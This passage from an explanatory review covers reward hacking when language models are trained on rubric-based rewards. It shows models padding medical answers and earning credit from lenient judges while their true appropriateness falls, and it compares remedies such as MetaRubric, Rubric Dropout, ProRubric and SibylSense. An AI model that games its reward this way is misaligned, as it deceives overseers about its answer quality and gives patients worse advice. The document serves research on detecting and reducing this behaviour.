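When a rubric is used once to grade finished answers, the response model hasn't adapted to the rubric's gaps, so a fault the rubric misses distorts the result only as often as the model happens to commit it. In training, the model gets a higher reward for anything that satisfies more criteria, with no penalty if it also introduces a fault the rubric misses.

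Suppose each extra sentence in a medical answer has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion, worth 1 point, and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers false claims, each sentence adds 0.2 points on average, so the model can raise its expected score by continuing to write. If one criterion deducts 5 points for a false claim, the first extra sentence changes the score by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 points on average. But the penalty applies only once, so an answer that already contains a false claim loses no more points for the next one.

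These results show the harm omissions can do, but they don't show that the generator left out its own failures. RubricHub's criteria came from several large models, and the model in training was a much smaller Qwen. A developer who uses a model's rubrics to train its successor would also risk the new model keeping the old one's faults, because nothing in the reward discourages them.

### Making the judge look for evidence

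Some remedies keep the requirements unchanged and try to stop the judge from passing answers that don't meet them. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the answer.

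They call this vacuous credit and measured it with a deletion test. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion during training, removing whatever the criterion required. As judges, GPT-4o mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers and the newer GPT-5.4 mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between training stages, a model rewords vague criteria, and criteria that the response model often fails gain weight. Each rewording must improve agreement with stronger judges and keep the original meaning.

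The method outperformed ordinary GRPO in all of Fan and Yoon's comparisons. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, rose by 6 to 20 points. The accuracy score on HealthBench's hard questions rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points, and scores on two sets of dental X-ray questions rose by 1.3 to 3.8 points. Only the X-ray training used generated rubrics. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, and PubMedQA used a fixed template.

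Each result comes from a single training run. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, did about as well on HealthBench for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 (13.3 against 13.0), so some of the gain may not depend on the rubric. Retraining that model from the start on the final reworded rubrics recovered only 5% of the gain, so the rewordings seem to help mostly when they respond to what the model is doing at the time.

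Because each rewording must keep the original meaning, this step can't add a missing requirement. However, MetaRubric lowers the reward for answers that are padded or off topic and caps the reward for answers that make unsupported claims, even if the rubric doesn't mention these faults. These checks are the same for every question, so they wouldn't catch a missing warning about heavy drinking.

### Dropping criteria at random

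In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change which criteria count at each training step. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the answers every 20 steps. Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on the hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

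Rubric dropout leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time. The grader uses the same subset for all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable.

There is a mathematical reason to expect randomly dropping rubric criteria to help, though Yang and colleagues treat it as intuition and not as an established mechanism. Suppose two answers each score 5 weighted points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 5 points and the other because of five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and about 1.1 for the second. The extra noise slows learning toward answers that depend on a single criterion.

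The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench, hard questions | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Criterion dropout barely changed the peak scores, so it mainly slows the decline afterward. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% was worse than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because the remaining copy still rewards the same behavior. Dropping similar criteria together improved the scores further.

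Rubric dropout grades with subsets of the full rubric, so it can't catch a failure that the full rubric omits. Claude also graded with fixed rubrics, so the measured gains are reductions in undeserved passes. They don't show whether the answers got shorter or more accurate in ways the rubrics don't cover.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to scoring with a weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important point by meeting easier criteria. A model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had agreed on for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

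On HealthBench, the study measured coverage, which is the usual score under each conversation's own criteria, and appropriateness, which is the score on the doctors' consensus criteria. Training Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical consultation. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group ends with a failure clause, which cancels that credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

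Suppose a model gives the acetaminophen dose in 10% of its responses, and the daily maximum and the advice about a doctor in 50% each. If the three criteria count equally in a sum, raising any one of them by 50 percentage points adds 0.17 to the average reward. The model will probably improve on the advice about a doctor, because that is easy. If a response must meet all three criteria to earn any reward, the same increase adds 0.125 for the dose but only 0.025 for the advice about a doctor, so training favors improving the dose.

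| Training reward (Qwen3-4B) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

These are averages over three runs. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing their scores contributes to it. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The single overall rating, which *Rubrics as Rewards* had already found to work better than a sum, did as well as ProRubric here and needs no regrouping. In science, however, it recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric.

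Even the best version scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, so summing the scores doesn't fully explain the drop. The group scores are still added together, and ProRubric's answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after.

The failure clauses are the only part of ProRubric that can add something the rubric omits. In a test before any training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But removing the clauses in training lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Most of the measured benefit came from combining existing criteria differently. The model that writes the clauses also has to anticipate the failure, as it would for any negative criterion.

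### Adding criteria during training

The most direct remedy for missing criteria is to write new ones as the response model changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 that do this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Rezaei and colleagues, updates the rubrics by comparing pairs of answers, since a rubric written before training can't account for habits the model picks up later. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, focuses on high-scoring answers, where a faulty reward does the most damage. Its generator compares these answers to find criteria that still separate them. Both methods can catch a new fault if some answers have it and others don't. If every answer has grown to 6,000 characters, comparing two of them is unlikely to lead the generator to add a criterion for brevity.

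An expert's answer provides a comparison from outside the group. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, score each new criterion by how much better the expert's answer does on it than the model's answers:

$$\alpha = v^{*}-\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n}$$

where $v^*$ is the judge's verdict on the expert's answer and $v_1$ to $v_n$ are its verdicts on the $n$ answers from the model. If the expert's answer states the daily maximum and one of four model answers does too, $\alpha$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Criteria with high scores go into a memory bank, and the generator reads the best ones from each category when it writes rubrics for new questions.

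The response model then trains on those rubrics. Once all its answers state the daily maximum, $\alpha$ drops to 0, and the method collects new answers and looks for criteria that the expert's answer passes and the model's answers still fail. If training has taught the model to pad its answers, a criterion such as "contains no advice unrelated to the fever" now scores well.

Xu and colleagues used only eight expert examples, with four model answers each. They report that models trained with their method did better on medical questions and summaries of government reports than models trained on static rubrics. The judge, o4-mini, used the expert's answer as its standard, which favors criteria chosen for matching expert answers.

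The generator, Qwen3-32B, never changes. After the first pass through the examples, it has to think of criteria without seeing the expert's answer, though that answer can still show that a proposed criterion is useful.
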